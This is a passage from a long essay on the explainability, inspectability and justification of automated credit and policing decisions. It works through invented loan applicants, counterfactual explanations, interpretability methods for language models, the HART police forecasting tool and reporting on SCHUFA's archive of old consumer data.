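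Two other papers from 2026 show that attributions can depend on which model is chosen. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) deals with factors that carry nearly the same information, such as the age of someone's oldest account and the age of their oldest credit card. Retraining may produce an equally good model that relies on the other factor. The paper proves that, for a single model trained on such data, no ranking of the factors can be faithful to the model, stable and complete at once. It notes that SHAP still computes the values correctly for each model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) examines 24 datasets and finds that accurate models of different types give different attributions. It proves that more data or better training will not close the gap if the real pattern contains an interaction.

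These results matter less to Ben than they might seem to, because he wants to know what the particular model that assessed him did. Even if the lender could have picked an equally accurate model that relied on other factors, it can still truthfully report how this one treated him. But it should not present the report as a discovery about what makes self-employed people default. Ben could also fairly ask why the lender chose this model, especially if another would have accepted him.

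### Looking inside a neural network

All the methods so far divide an output among the inputs. This is less helpful when a language model has read Ben's whole file and recommended refusing him. SHAP could give each word a share, but the shares would not show whether the network combined "freelance", "March" and "overdue" into something like unstable income, or how much that affected the recommendation. Reading the parameters does not show this either, because one unit often responds to several unrelated things and a concept is usually spread over many units.

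Interpretability researchers therefore study activations, the numbers a network computes between input and output. They look for patterns of activation, called features, that correspond to recognisable concepts. They then describe the network's activity on a given input as a combination of a few features, trace how these affect one another, and check the result by changing a feature and seeing whether the output changes.

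Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, applied this approach to individual answers in its 2025 circuit-tracing work. Its researchers trained a substitute for part of the network, built from features that are easier to interpret because few are active at once. For a single prompt, they drew a graph of which features influenced which. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with those for California changed the answer to "Sacramento".

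The influences in such a graph add up much like the terms of Ana's score, but only because the researchers hold parts of the network fixed, including its attention patterns, which determine which earlier words the network draws on at each step. The graph therefore does not explain why the network drew on one part of the prompt and not another, which could be the most important question when the prompt is a loan file.

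The substitute also misses some of what the original computes, and the graphs include error terms for the missing part. The researchers reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs showed only a fraction of the computation. An applicant given such a graph could therefore be missing part of the explanation for the decision.

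Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic present a different tool, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). It aims to find the concepts that a network is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. For each layer of the network, the researchers calculate:

J = average of (change in final activations / small change in this layer's activations)

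J is an average over positions in the text and over a thousand prompts. Multiplying a layer's activations by J estimates their typical effect on the final layer, and the network's usual last step turns that estimate into a ranked list of words. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to count to five and introspect deeply. The lens listed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

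The averaging makes the lens better at identifying concepts than at measuring their effects in one case. J describes the typical effect of an activation pattern across a thousand prompts, but the same pattern may have an unusual effect in Ben's file. To test for actual effects, Gurnee and colleagues changed the activations. When they suppressed all the patterns that the lens identifies, the model could still write fluently and draw many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. This is good evidence that the patterns help produce answers, and it also shows that much of the model's processing happens outside them.

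They acknowledge that most of the network's features lie outside this set and that the lens captures it only approximately. The basic lens finds only concepts that match a single token (a word or piece of a word in the model's vocabulary), so it could list "risk" more easily than "unstable income". Its output is mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an outside explainer, reproduces a small example on an open model, which shows that other people can use the tool but does not test the larger claims about Claude.

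A layer's activity can also be divided into these patterns in more than one way, because there are more patterns than dimensions. Suppose a layer had only two numbers, and the patterns for "income", "risk" and "precarious" were (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If the activity on Ben's file were (1, 1), it could be "income" plus "risk", or just "precarious". Gurnee and colleagues deal with this by allowing only a small number of patterns at a time, but they describe the exact limit as somewhat arbitrary. A limit of one would make the answer "precarious" here. As with the even split of Ben's 30 points, part of the answer comes from the rule rather than the network.

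Changing the activations partly avoids this choice, because the output either changes or it doesn't. Suppose an engineer suppressed a pattern for irregular income and the model stopped recommending refusal. She then restored that pattern, suppressed one for late payment, and got the same result. She would know that both mattered to the recommendation, but she could not tell Ben how much each one counted. The two effects might overlap, just as removing either factor from his record would have been enough to get him the loan.

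## Explainability: why this decision and not another

Ben could learn that a change to either factor would have got him the loan, even if he didn't learn how many points each one carried. That would answer the question people usually ask after a refusal, "Why did the lender refuse me instead of accepting me?" A decision is explainable if someone can give the person a true and understandable answer to that question.

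In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the computer scientist Tim Miller reviewed research in philosophy and psychology on how people explain things to one another. He concluded that everyday explanations are contrastive, selective and social.

A contrastive explanation accounts for why one thing happened and not another. The explanation of Ana's refusal therefore depends on which alternative she has in mind.

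| Alternative Ana has in mind | What made the difference |
|---|---|
| The lender accepted her colleague (4 years, no missed payments, 1 enquiry, score 565) | Her missed payment and her second enquiry |
| The lender accepted her aunt (8 years, 1 missed payment, 2 enquiries, score 570) | The age of her account |
| The lender advertised a threshold of 480 in January, which she would have passed | The lender raised the threshold to 560 |

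Ana's record and score are the same in every row, but the answers have nothing in common.

Explanations are selective because any event has far more causes than people want to hear. Miller found that people tend to pick causes that are unusual or that somebody chose. Both tendencies would lead a loan officer to mention Ana's missed payment, since only one applicant in ten has one. But the lender would have refused her even without it, so an officer who explained the refusal by mentioning it could mislead her without saying anything false.

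Explanations are social in that people fit them to what the listener already knows. If Ana had worked in a bank, nobody would need to tell her what a credit enquiry is.

An explanation must be faithful to what produced the decision, understandable to the person who asked, and relevant to their purpose. "You earn too little" is easy to understand and would give Ana something to work on, but it is false, because the formula doesn't use income. A printout of a neural network's parameters is faithful but not understandable. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, point out that some networks have more than ten million parameters, while people can hold about seven items in mind at once. "You were 70 points short" is faithful and understandable, but it doesn't tell Ana what to work on.

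### The nearest case with a different outcome

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell think an explanation can help people understand a decision, contest it or get a different result in future, and that none of these requires describing the model's internal logic. They propose counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have had to be different about the case for the decision to change. For example, a lender might tell an applicant that it refused him a loan because he earned £30,000 and would have approved it if he had earned £45,000.

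Ideally, the explanation describes the nearest case that gets the other outcome. If x is the person's record, f the model, y′ the desired output and d a measure of distance between records, then:

x′ = the record with the smallest d(x, x′) for which f(x′) = y′

Software can search for x′ by minimising:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term grows as the output gets further from the target, and the second grows as the new record gets further from the original. The number λ sets the weight of the first term, and the software raises it until the output is close enough to the target. The search resembles training, except that it adjusts one person's data and keeps the model's parameters fixed. Searches from different starting points can end at different records, which gives several explanations.

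Ana's formula is simple enough to search by hand. The target is any score of at least 560.

| What would have been different | Record | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payment | 4, 0, 2 | 550 | Refused |
| No enquiries | 4, 1, 0 | 520 | Refused |
| No missed payment and one enquiry fewer | 4, 0, 1 | 565 | Accepted |
| No missed payment and one more year of history | 5, 0, 2 | 570 | Accepted |
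| Two more years of history and no enquiries | 6, 1, 0 | 560 | Accepted |
| Three more years of history and one enquiry fewer | 7, 1, 1 | 565 | Accepted |
| Four more years of history | 8, 1, 2 | 570 | Accepted |

If years can change only in whole numbers, the last five rows are the only ways to get Ana accepted without changing more than necessary. Undoing any part of the change in one of those rows would put her below 560 again.

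The table also shows that a factor can make a large contribution without being decisive. The missed payment counted most against Ana when the baseline was all zeros, but removing it would not have got her the loan. The age of her account counted in her favour, yet it is the only factor that could have reversed the refusal by itself. A small contribution can also decide a case. An applicant with Ana's record and no missed payment scores 550, and would get the loan with one fewer enquiry, which is worth 15 points.

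### How the distance measure chooses the answer

Ana now has five true explanations. Which one is nearest depends on how the lender measures distance, and several measures are reasonable.

| Change to Ana's record | Factors changed | Units changed | Units changed, counting age in months | Years she would have to wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payment, one enquiry fewer | 2 | 2 | 2 | Impossible |
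| No missed payment, one more year | 2 | 2 | 13 | Impossible |
| Two more years, no enquiries | 2 | 4 | 26 | 2 |
| Three more years, one enquiry fewer | 2 | 4 | 37 | 3 |
| Four more years | 1 | 4 | 48 | 4 |

If the lender counts the factors changed, the nearest case is the one with four more years of history. If it counts units of change, the first two rows tie, but switching from years to months breaks the tie. If it compares how soon Ana could reach each case, the third row is nearest, because she cannot undo a missed payment.

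To stop the choice of units from deciding the matter, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much people typically vary in that factor:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of factor k, which is the median distance between people's values and the median value in the data. A change counts as small if people commonly differ by that much. Explanations found with the measure also tend to change only a few factors, which makes them shorter.

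The formula doesn't work for Ana's lender without an adjustment. Nine in ten applicants have no missed payments, so both the median and the median absolute deviation are 0, and the formula divides by zero. The lender would have to replace that zero with another number. If the number were very small, any change to the missed payment would produce an enormous distance, and the explanation would never mention the missed payment. If the deviations for account age and enquiries were 5 years and 1 enquiry, the last three rows of the table would have distances of 2.4, 1.6 and 0.8. The last row is the closest, so Ana would be told only that her account needed to be four years older.

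Wachter and colleagues describe their distance measure as a sensible first choice that people should adapt to the task. They show how much the choice of measure matters with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and score on the LSAT, the law school entrance exam. They asked what would have had to be different for each student to get an average prediction. One white student had a grade average of 2.7 and an LSAT score of 18.3. When they measured distance by squaring the changes without adjusting for units, the answer was an LSAT score of 20.6 and a grade average of 8.4, which no student could have. With their own measure, the answer for the same student and network was an LSAT score of 34.9 and an unchanged grade average.

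Even a well-chosen counterfactual holds everything else constant, although a person's other circumstances may change. "You would need four more years of history" is true of the formula if Ana's two enquiries stay on her record. But if she seeks no other credit, the enquiries will lapse and two years will be enough. Wachter and colleagues deliberately leave out such connections. They argue that a model of how people's circumstances affect one another would be difficult to build and to explain to the public, and that treating each factor as independent makes sense for finding errors in the data. Their argument is good when Ana wants to check her record, but weaker when she wants advice.

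The nearest counterfactual, meaning the most similar input that would have changed the decision, may be one that could not exist. Image classifiers can be fooled by changes too slight for a person to see, and searching for such changes is nearly the same as searching for counterfactuals. It might be true that a system would have recognised someone's face if a few hundred pixels had been imperceptibly lighter, but telling her so would not help her. Wachter and colleagues accept that counterfactuals are not yet reliable explanations for such data.

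### Who picks the explanation

Wachter and colleagues recommend offering people several different counterfactuals, but someone has to select them. Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that whoever selects them gains power over the person who receives them. She is writing about governments, and her main example is software that estimates the risk of harm to a child at home. If such a system told parents what they must change to keep their child, its suggestions might range from being on time for appointments to moving house. The parents could not check whether a change made sense or whether an easier one would do, and they could hardly refuse to try. They would have more power to get what they wanted, but only by letting an official system direct their private lives.

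Ana is in a milder version of this position. If the lender tells her only that she needs four more years of history, she can't know that two years without new enquiries would be enough. But she can try another lender, while parents dealing with the state have no such option. Her lender could also easily fix the problem by printing all five alternatives. Pamuk agrees that a complete list need not be a problem, but says that existing methods usually find only a few counterfactuals, and that some of the best find just one.

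She also objects that counterfactual explanations place responsibility for the outcome on the individual. The definition used by Wachter and colleagues encourages this because it varies the person's record but not the rule. A search based on that definition will never find "If we had kept the threshold at 480, you would have got the loan", which is as true as anything in the tables and, for many purposes, the most important thing Ana could learn.

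### Explanation and justification

Ana could accept every figure in the tables and still think the lender was wrong to refuse her. She would then be asking for a justification, which shows that the decision was right or permitted. The difference between explanation and justification is easiest to see when a rule is simple but strange.

Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas, in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), distinguish models that people cannot follow from models they can follow but that rest on relationships they find baffling. Suppose a lender's training data showed that people who apply after midnight default more often, so it deducts 25 points from them. Anyone can understand the deduction and the counterfactual, which is that applying at noon would have avoided it. But the applicant still doesn't know why the hour should matter, and a clearer description of the model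 would not help, because the model contains no reason. Selbst and Barocas therefore want organisations to explain how they developed the model as well as how it works. The lender would have to say why it included the time of application and why it expected the pattern to last.

An applicant's sense that a factor is odd does not settle whether the lender may use it. Wachter and colleagues cite a study in which relying mainly on features that people considered fair made an algorithm's results less accurate and slightly more racist.

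Other writers have tried to say what a justification should contain. In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh grounds the right in "informed self-advocacy", people's ability to look after their interests within institutions that have power over them. She argues that this requires knowing how the rules led to a decision and why those rules are appropriate. *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (Kolarova and Schmude, 2025) defines a justification as a description of the norms and values that guide a system's use. It excludes text that merely rationalises a single decision afterwards. This restriction is useful because a lender could generate a plausible defence of almost any refusal.

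The most detailed proposal is "design publicity", by Michele Loi, Andrea Ferrario and Eleonora Viganò. In Ganapini's summary (*Transparency as design publicity*, 2021), an organisation would disclose the goal of its system, how it translated that goal into mathematics, and the tests and data it used to check the result. It would also disclose the values it built in, the trade-offs it made and how well the system achieves its aims in use. Ana's lender might have to say that its goal is to lend to people who will repay, that it counts someone as not repaying after three missed instalments, and that it raised the threshold to cut its losses, although this meant refusing more people who would have repaid. Ana could object to any of these choices, but hardly to the sum 500 + 80 − 60 − 30 = 490.

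Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, applies the same idea to credit scoring. He argues that consumers who ask for explanations tend to get either too little, such as being told that a black box was involved, or formulas and weights with no clear connection to their situation. He calls the result a "regulatory fiction", in which organisations formally comply with transparency rules while the consumer learns nothing useful. He thinks consumers need "justifiable" AI, whose decisions someone can defend by legal, procedural and social standards.

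Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how someone arrived at a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is what supports it. A chemist may get an idea from a dream, but other chemists will judge it only by experiment. The comparison only partly fits loans, because whether a decision is acceptable partly depends on what actually produced it. If a lender refused someone because of her age, it could not put this right by pointing out that her payment history would also have justified a refusal.

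Górski wants to keep technical explanations, despite his paper's title. He interprets the right to explanation broadly, to include both technical explanations and a legal justification. He notes that an explanation can reveal that a model discriminates by age, which a person could then use in court.

### Why disputing a justification takes an explanation

Suppose the lender defends its refusal of Ana with excellent evidence that people who miss payments are more likely to default. If she knows only that the missed payment counted against her, she will probably spend her appeal arguing about that payment. She might prove that the clerk mistyped her record, only to be refused again with a score of 550. But if she knows that she would have scored 550 without the missed payment, she can reply that the lender's evidence doesn't justify refusing her, and that it must also defend its use of account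 age and enquiries, or its threshold.

The law school example shows the same thing with higher stakes. Wachter and colleagues looked for changes that would have given Black students an average predicted grade, and found that the students would have had to be white as well as have different exam scores. No one would have included this dependence on race in a statement of the system's values, but once it was visible, the designers would have to justify it or change the network.

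A counterfactual can show that a factor affected a decision, but a factor it leaves out may also have mattered. The explanations for white students never mentioned race, although the network used race to assess them too. A lender therefore could not clear itself of discrimination by collecting explanations that never mention ethnicity. Wachter and colleagues think large-scale statistics are generally a better way to uncover systematic bias than explanations of individual decisions.

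Pamuk goes further in that direction. She proposes "system-level justifications", in which those responsible for a public system would defend how it distributes benefits and burdens across the population, by standards chosen through politics. People could then challenge the rule together instead of each trying to satisfy it alone. Such a justification could expose a harsh threshold or a bad proxy, but it would probably not reveal a typing error in Ana's file. Ganapini makes a similar point in her summary of design publicity. Its proposers are suspicious of counterfactuals, but she would keep them for checking what might have gone wrong.

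### How people react to explanations

Several experiments have tested how explanations affect the people who receive them, but most measure people's opinions of the decision rather than their understanding of it.

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, compared four styles of explanation that were then attracting interest. This is how each might look for Ana:

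| Style | What it gives | For Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Input influence | How much each factor counted | +80 for account age, −60 for the missed payment, −30 for enquiries |
| Sensitivity | How far each factor would have had to differ | 8 years of history would have been enough, but no change to missed payments or enquiries alone |
| Case-based | A similar past case | A borrower with a 4-year-old account, 1 missed payment and 3 enquiries defaulted |
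| Demographic | Results for similar people | The lender refuses 38% of applicants in her age group |

The sensitivity style is a simple kind of counterfactual explanation. Because it changes only one factor at a time, it misses four of Ana's five alternatives.

Binns and colleagues invented cases in which a computer denied someone a loan, a promotion or cheap car insurance, moved them off an overbooked flight, or froze their bank account. They first asked 19 people to think aloud while reading them. Participants liked explanations that suggested something the person could do, and disliked those that didn't. One asked, "What do you do with '1.5% of women have had their accounts frozen'?" Some objected to judging anyone by what similar people had done, however clear the explanation.

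A later online experiment had 325 participants in five groups. Four groups each saw a single style of explanation throughout, and the fifth saw none. Everyone read 12 cases and rated, on a five-point scale, whether they understood the process, whether it was fair, whether it used appropriate factors and whether the person deserved the outcome. The style made little difference. It had a statistically significant effect on whether people thought the factors appropriate (p = 0.001) and, in loan cases only, on whether they thought the process fair (p = 0.046). The second result is only just below the usual 0.05 threshold, which is weak evidence when researchers run several tests.

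In another experiment, 65 people read about someone whom four lenders or insurers had turned down, each giving a different style of explanation. Style mattered more than in the first experiment, affecting ratings of fairness and of the factors in both loan and insurance cases, and ratings of whether the person deserved the outcome in loan cases. Case-based explanations were rated worst, particularly compared with sensitivity explanations. Binns and colleagues suggest that people who see one style repeatedly get used to it and focus on the facts of the case, whereas comparing styles makes the differences stand out. Most applicants get one explanation from one lender, so the first experiment is probably the better guide to how they would react.

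The ratings also show that people who understood the process did not necessarily think the outcome was deserved. The correlation between the two was only 0.36, compared with 0.69 between thinking the process fair and thinking the outcome deserved.

A more recent study in Dublin found much larger effects, but it compared explanations with no explanation. According to the UCD Smurfit School press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, researchers asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group received an explanation of how the AI worked, another received an explanation of how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received none. Participants answered on seven-point scales.

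| Average rating | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked), 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

Even with an explanation, the average participant still leaned towards appealing. Explaining how the AI worked reduced the wish to appeal almost as much as explaining the recommendation itself, with a difference of 0.13 points. The court could have explained how the AI worked before the case began, so most of the effect cannot come from learning why the court decided as it did.

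The researchers' analysis suggests another cause. People trusted the process more when an explanation made them feel that the court respected them, and this feeling accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. This fits earlier research on human officials. Ansems, Van den Bos and Mak (2023), in *Experimental insight into the fair process effect and its boundary conditions*, note that many studies have found that people who feel fairly treated trust legal authorities more and are less inclined to protest against their decisions.

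People who imagine losing a case also have much less at stake than people who actually lose one. Someone who stands to lose her home might read the explanation more carefully, or not care about it at all. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) looked for but found no study of how AI-assisted processes in the UK justice system affected the people whose own legal matters went through them.

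### Why greater trust does not show that an explanation is good

Neither experiment tested whether explanations were faithful. Binns and colleagues wrote their explanations for invented decisions, with no model behind them. They said that faithfulness was not their concern, but they recognised the danger that explanations might be only "comforting stories". If the lender told Ana, politely and in detail but falsely, that it had refused her because of her income, she might well feel respected, trust the lender more and decide not to appeal.

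A true explanation can also reduce trust, and sometimes it should. If Ana learns that her file contains three missed payments when she has missed only one, she ought to trust the lender less and appeal. An experiment that counted appeals as failures would score this explanation badly, even though it helped her find the error.

Average figures cannot distinguish between the two kinds of explanation. Suppose a lender refuses 100 people, 20 of them because of mistakes in their records. Without explanations, 60 people appeal, including 12 of the 20. The lender tries two explanations on similar groups, and each reduces appeals to 40. With the first, 8 people with mistakes in their records appeal and 32 without. With the second, 16 people with mistakes appeal and 24 without. The first explanation discouraged everyone equally, whereas the second helped people work out whether they had been wronged.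 To tell them apart, researchers would have to include wrong decisions in their experiments and record who appeals against them.

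## Whether the three requirements are independent

An explanation can help Ana decide whether to appeal only if it is true. It may seem that nobody can produce a true one without meeting the other two requirements first. Felzmann and colleagues invite this view when they write that one should be able to inspect, decompose and "ultimately" explain. As an argument, it goes like this:

1. Nobody can explain a decision without knowing how much each factor counted.
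2. Nobody can know how much each factor counted without inspecting the system.
3. So inspecting, decomposing and explaining are stages of one requirement, and anyone who has reached a later stage must have passed through the earlier ones.

The argument claims that each stage is necessary for the next, not that it is sufficient. A system that people can inspect but cannot explain is therefore consistent with the argument. A counterexample would have to be a decision that people can explain without decomposing it, or decompose without inspecting the system.

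### Explaining without decomposing

Suppose a lender keeps its formula secret but tells people whether it would accept a trial application. After it refuses Ana, she tests altered versions of her record. She finds that she would have got the loan with no missed payment and one enquiry fewer, and that neither change would have been enough alone. This counterfactual is true and short, and it explains why the lender refused her instead of accepting her. But she can't work out from it how much each factor counted, because very different formulas would have given the same answers.

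| Secret formula | Ana's record | No missed payment | One enquiry fewer | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 + 20 × years − 60 × missed − 15 × enquiries | 490 | 550 | 505 | 565 |
| 545 + 20 × years − 20 × missed − 60 × enquiries | 485 | 505 | 545 | 565 |

With a threshold of 560, each formula accepts her only if she makes both changes. The missed payment accounts for 60 of the 75 points between her score and the accepted score under the first formula, and 20 of the 80 points under the second.

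Decomposing a decision means stating how much each part counted, and the counterfactual only picks out two factors that mattered. Someone who believes in stages could reply that picking them out already decomposes the decision a little. But if naming a factor were enough, premise 1 would be true only because almost any explanation names one, and decomposing would no longer be a separate stage.

### Decomposing without inspecting

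Suppose the secretive lender sends Ana a letter listing a starting score of 500, +80 for the age of her account, −60 for the missed payment and −30 for the enquiries. She then has a complete decomposition of her score, although she hasn't inspected anything. If the letter leaves out the threshold, she doesn't have an explanation either, because she can't tell whether she fell short by 1 point or by 300.

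Premise 2 is true in the sense that the lender's software needed access to the formula to print those points. But inspectability depends on whether someone can check what the lender ran, and the software has access to the formula even if the lender keeps it secret.

Ana's trial applications aren't inspection, because she can't learn from them which version of the system refused her or what data it used. Opening the refusal letter is also contact with the system, so contact alone can't be enough for inspection.

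### The eight combinations

An organisation can meet or fail each of the three requirements, so there are eight combinations. Four of them are possible under the stages argument. In this table, a requirement counts as met only if people already have the information it covers, not if an expert could eventually work it out.

| Inspect | Decompose | Explain | Case | Allowed by the stages argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
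| No | No | No | A secret system and a letter that says only "refused" | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | A neural network that judges photographs, with open parameters and full logs | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | A published rule with 400 factors | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Ana's original lender, with a published formula and complete records | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | A secret scorecard whose letters print the points but not the threshold | No |
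| No | No | Yes | A counterfactual found by querying a closed system | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | The same scorecard, if the letters add the threshold and the records that would have passed | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | An open neural network that an engineer has rerun without the missed payment | No |

Every row has a case, though some are less secure than others. Suppose the rule with 400 factors refuses a man who is 70 points short, and no single factor lowers his score by more than 2 points compared with an applicant who just passes. He can check all 400 contributions and their sum, but at least 35 of them would have had to differ for him to pass, and nobody can take in a list that long. If 150 of the factors concerned late payments and together took 60 points off his score, "mostly your late payments" would be a good answer. So the case works only if the factors don't fall into groups that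 mean something to him.

The two neural networks differ mainly in their inputs. An engineer can delete a missed payment from a credit record and run the network again, and the applicant will understand the result. The engineer can also alter a photograph of a damaged car until an insurer's network accepts the claim, but the alteration may be a scatter of pixel changes too faint to see. She could then calculate how much each input contributed to either decision, but she can explain the credit decision without that calculation, and the car owner would learn little from it.

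### A police forecast with millions of decision points

The Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) shows that access alone can be of little help. Durham Constabulary, a police force in England, built it with the University of Cambridge and launched it in 2017 to help custody officers judge whether a suspect would offend again. *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini, 2018) describes how it worked. HART was a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each learn from a different random sample of past cases. It had 509 trees and used 34 facts about each suspect, mostly criminal history but also age, gender and postcode. Each tree voted for high risk (a serious offence within two years), moderate risk (a less serious one) or low risk (none), and HART assigned the label with the most votes.

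Scantamburlo and colleagues put the number of decision points in HART's trees at nearly 4.5 million. *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018) puts it at over 4.2 million. Two of that summary's four authors came from the institutions that built HART. By either figure, there were more than 8,000 decision points per tree.

Secrecy was not the main obstacle to explaining the Durham Police system's decisions. The BBC's *Durham Police AI to help with custody decisions* reported that an audit trail would be available to show how the system had arrived at any given decision. Oswald and colleagues write that the force could make all the details public, but people would need a huge amount of time and effort to understand them fully. Scantamburlo and colleagues conclude that nobody can explain an individual decision of this kind.

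That conclusion is too strong. A suspect's record follows only one route through each tree. If the trees were evenly balanced, it would meet about 13 questions per tree and some 6,600 in total, still far too many to read. But an officer with access could change one fact and count the votes again. Suppose 250 trees vote for high risk, 240 for moderate and 19 for low. The officer enters a different postcode, and 12 trees switch from high to moderate. Moderate risk now wins by 252 votes to 238. The suspect would have a short, true explanation, and it would matter to him because a moderate forecast could make him eligible for a programme offering an alternative to prosecution.

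The developers told a parliamentary inquiry that living in a given postcode "has no direct impact on the result", because the system combines postcode with the other predictors in thousands of ways. In this example, the postcode determines the label even though the system combines it with the other predictors in this way.

Access to HART therefore did not amount to understanding it, but it would have allowed someone to work out an explanation. In the ALGO-CARE checklist for police forces, Oswald and colleagues recognise that this takes extra work. They ask whether information is available about how each factor affects the final score, and whether the force can call on a data scientist to explain and justify the tool, as it would call on a forensic pathologist.

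### True explanations and grounds for believing them

A better argument for treating inspection as fundamental is to suppose that two secretive lenders send Ana identical letters, each blaming her missed payment and her second enquiry. The first lender is truthful. The second deducted the points because of the district she lives in, and its software relabelled the deductions before printing the letter. The figures add up in both letters, and Ana cannot tell which is true. Trial applications might expose the second lender, but only if it runs them through the system that decides real cases.

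This shows that an outsider who cannot inspect a system, or rely on some substitute for inspection, cannot verify that a printed decomposition or explanation describes the system that made the decision. The explanation may still be true and complete. The first lender's letter matches what produced the refusal, so it is true whether or not anyone inspects the system, but Ana has no good reason to believe it.

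The stages argument confuses whether an explanation is true with whether someone has good reason to believe it. An explanation can be true even if nobody inspects the system, but inspection is one of the best ways to get good reason to believe it. Ana might instead rely on an auditor who has seen the formula, or on a cryptographic proof. Heavy fines for false letters would also give her some reason for confidence, although she would not have verified anything.

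An explanation can also come before an inspection. If the explanation in Ana's letter refers to three missed payments and she has missed only one, she has a reason to demand an inspection, and the inspector knows where to look.

### SCHUFA's archive of old data

In July 2026, a few months after SCHUFA introduced its score with published points, the German news organisations NDR and Süddeutsche Zeitung reported that the agency kept a second collection of data that consumers could not see. According to netzpolitik.org's summary, *Schufa speichert alte Datensätze über Millionen von Menschen*, the archive included old loans, personal insolvencies and debts that people had often settled years before. None of it appeared in the copies of their data that people received from SCHUFA on request. WNOZ's *Schufa speichert historische Daten von Verbrauchern* reports that SCHUFA confirmed the records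 went back up to ten years, and that a spokesman called 68 million people a realistic figure.

SCHUFA argues in its defence that the old data do not enter anyone's current score. Ernicke (2026), in *Schufa*, reports that the agency says it uses them to calculate the score a person would have had in the past and check whether that score would have predicted the person's later payment problems. Hesse (2026), in *Streit um „Schattendatenbank“*, reports that SCHUFA calls the collection a separate archive, which it needs for legal records, data protection checks and the development and testing of scores. SCHUFA also argued that its data copies were complete enough, because consumers mainly want to know their current credit standing and which data affect it.

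If the defence is accurate, the points that SCHUFA printed for its customers' borrowers were correct. Jonas can test this to some extent. If the data he can see add up to exactly 664 points in the published table, and his score is 664, there is no room in the total for a hidden insolvency. The published decomposition then gives him evidence about a system he cannot fully inspect.

The points don't show Jonas how else the archive is used. According to the netzpolitik.org report, companies could also obtain people's historical scores from SCHUFA. Claudio Zeitz-Brandmeyer, a consumer advocate quoted by WNOZ, doubts that companies would use such data only for tests, since they would be tempted to use it in lending decisions too. SCHUFA says that it strictly limits the data to testing and control, and that the details never leave the agency. But if a bank did refuse Jonas because of an old score,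 his twelve current figures would not show it.

SCHUFA has a point about keeping records, because nobody can recalculate a 2023 score without the data from that year. Ruth Janal, a law professor, accepts that an agency may keep some old data to check a score's reliability, but says that a much smaller set would be enough. If only SCHUFA could consult the archive, it could defend its scores with records that consumers could not use to challenge them.

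The privacy group noyb argues that SCHUFA merely hid the data it claimed to have deleted, according to PPC Land's *schufa faces injunction over shadow database on 69 million consumers*. Noyb sent the agency a cease-and-desist letter in August, and Hesse reports that SCHUFA let the 9 September deadline pass without signing. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse has been examining whether SCHUFA must tell people about the old data, according to taz's *Medienbericht über Schattendatenbank*. In October, Heck and Hampel (2026) reported in *Schufa gibt jetzt Auskunft zu Geheim-Archiv* that the agency would now show people what the archive holds on them.

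### What contesting a decision also takes

Suppose Ana's lender meets all three requirements and she has good reason to believe everything it tells her. She might still be unable to show that it should have lent her the money. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what evidence should lead a decision-maker to reverse a decision by its own standards. They distinguish the actual decision from two kinds of correct decision:

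- Normatively correct: lend if y = 1
- Epistemically correct: lend if p(x) > τ
- Actual decision: lend if p̂(x̃) > τ

Here y is 1 if the person would repay, p(x) is the true probability of repayment for people with her true record x, and τ is the minimum probability the lender requires. The lender doesn't know y or p. It has only its model's estimate p̂ and the record x̃ in its files, either of which may be wrong.

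HART shows how much the two kinds of correctness can differ. Scantamburlo and colleagues report that when its developers tested it on cases from 2013, only about 34% of the suspects it labelled high risk went on to commit a serious offence within two years. About two thirds of those labels were therefore wrong about the person, but some may still have been the right forecast given the suspect's record, because the police had chosen to err on the side of caution.

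Freiesleben and colleagues argue that common explanations provide weak grounds for reversing a decision, even if the person's intuitions about fair treatment are correct. Suppose an applicant scores 550 with Ana's lender and would have passed with one fewer enquiry. If he is right that people this similar should get the same decision, the counterfactual proves that the lender is wrong either to reject him or to accept someone with one fewer enquiry, but it doesn't show which.

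They prove similar limits for LIME and anchors, which are sets of conditions under which similar cases nearly always get the same decision. For example, if LIME showed that asking for a larger loan improved an applicant's chances, she could fairly conclude that the model was wrong about someone like her, but not that it was wrong about her.

These results cover only part of what people mean by contesting a decision. Freiesleben and colleagues set aside objections to the decision-maker's standards, but an explanation can be decisive for those objections, for instance if it shows that a model relies on race.

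For the cases they do consider, they want people to have four things:

- a report of how far equally good models disagree about them
- the personal data that the decision used
- limited access to the model, so that they can try other values
- a chance to submit information that the model did not consider

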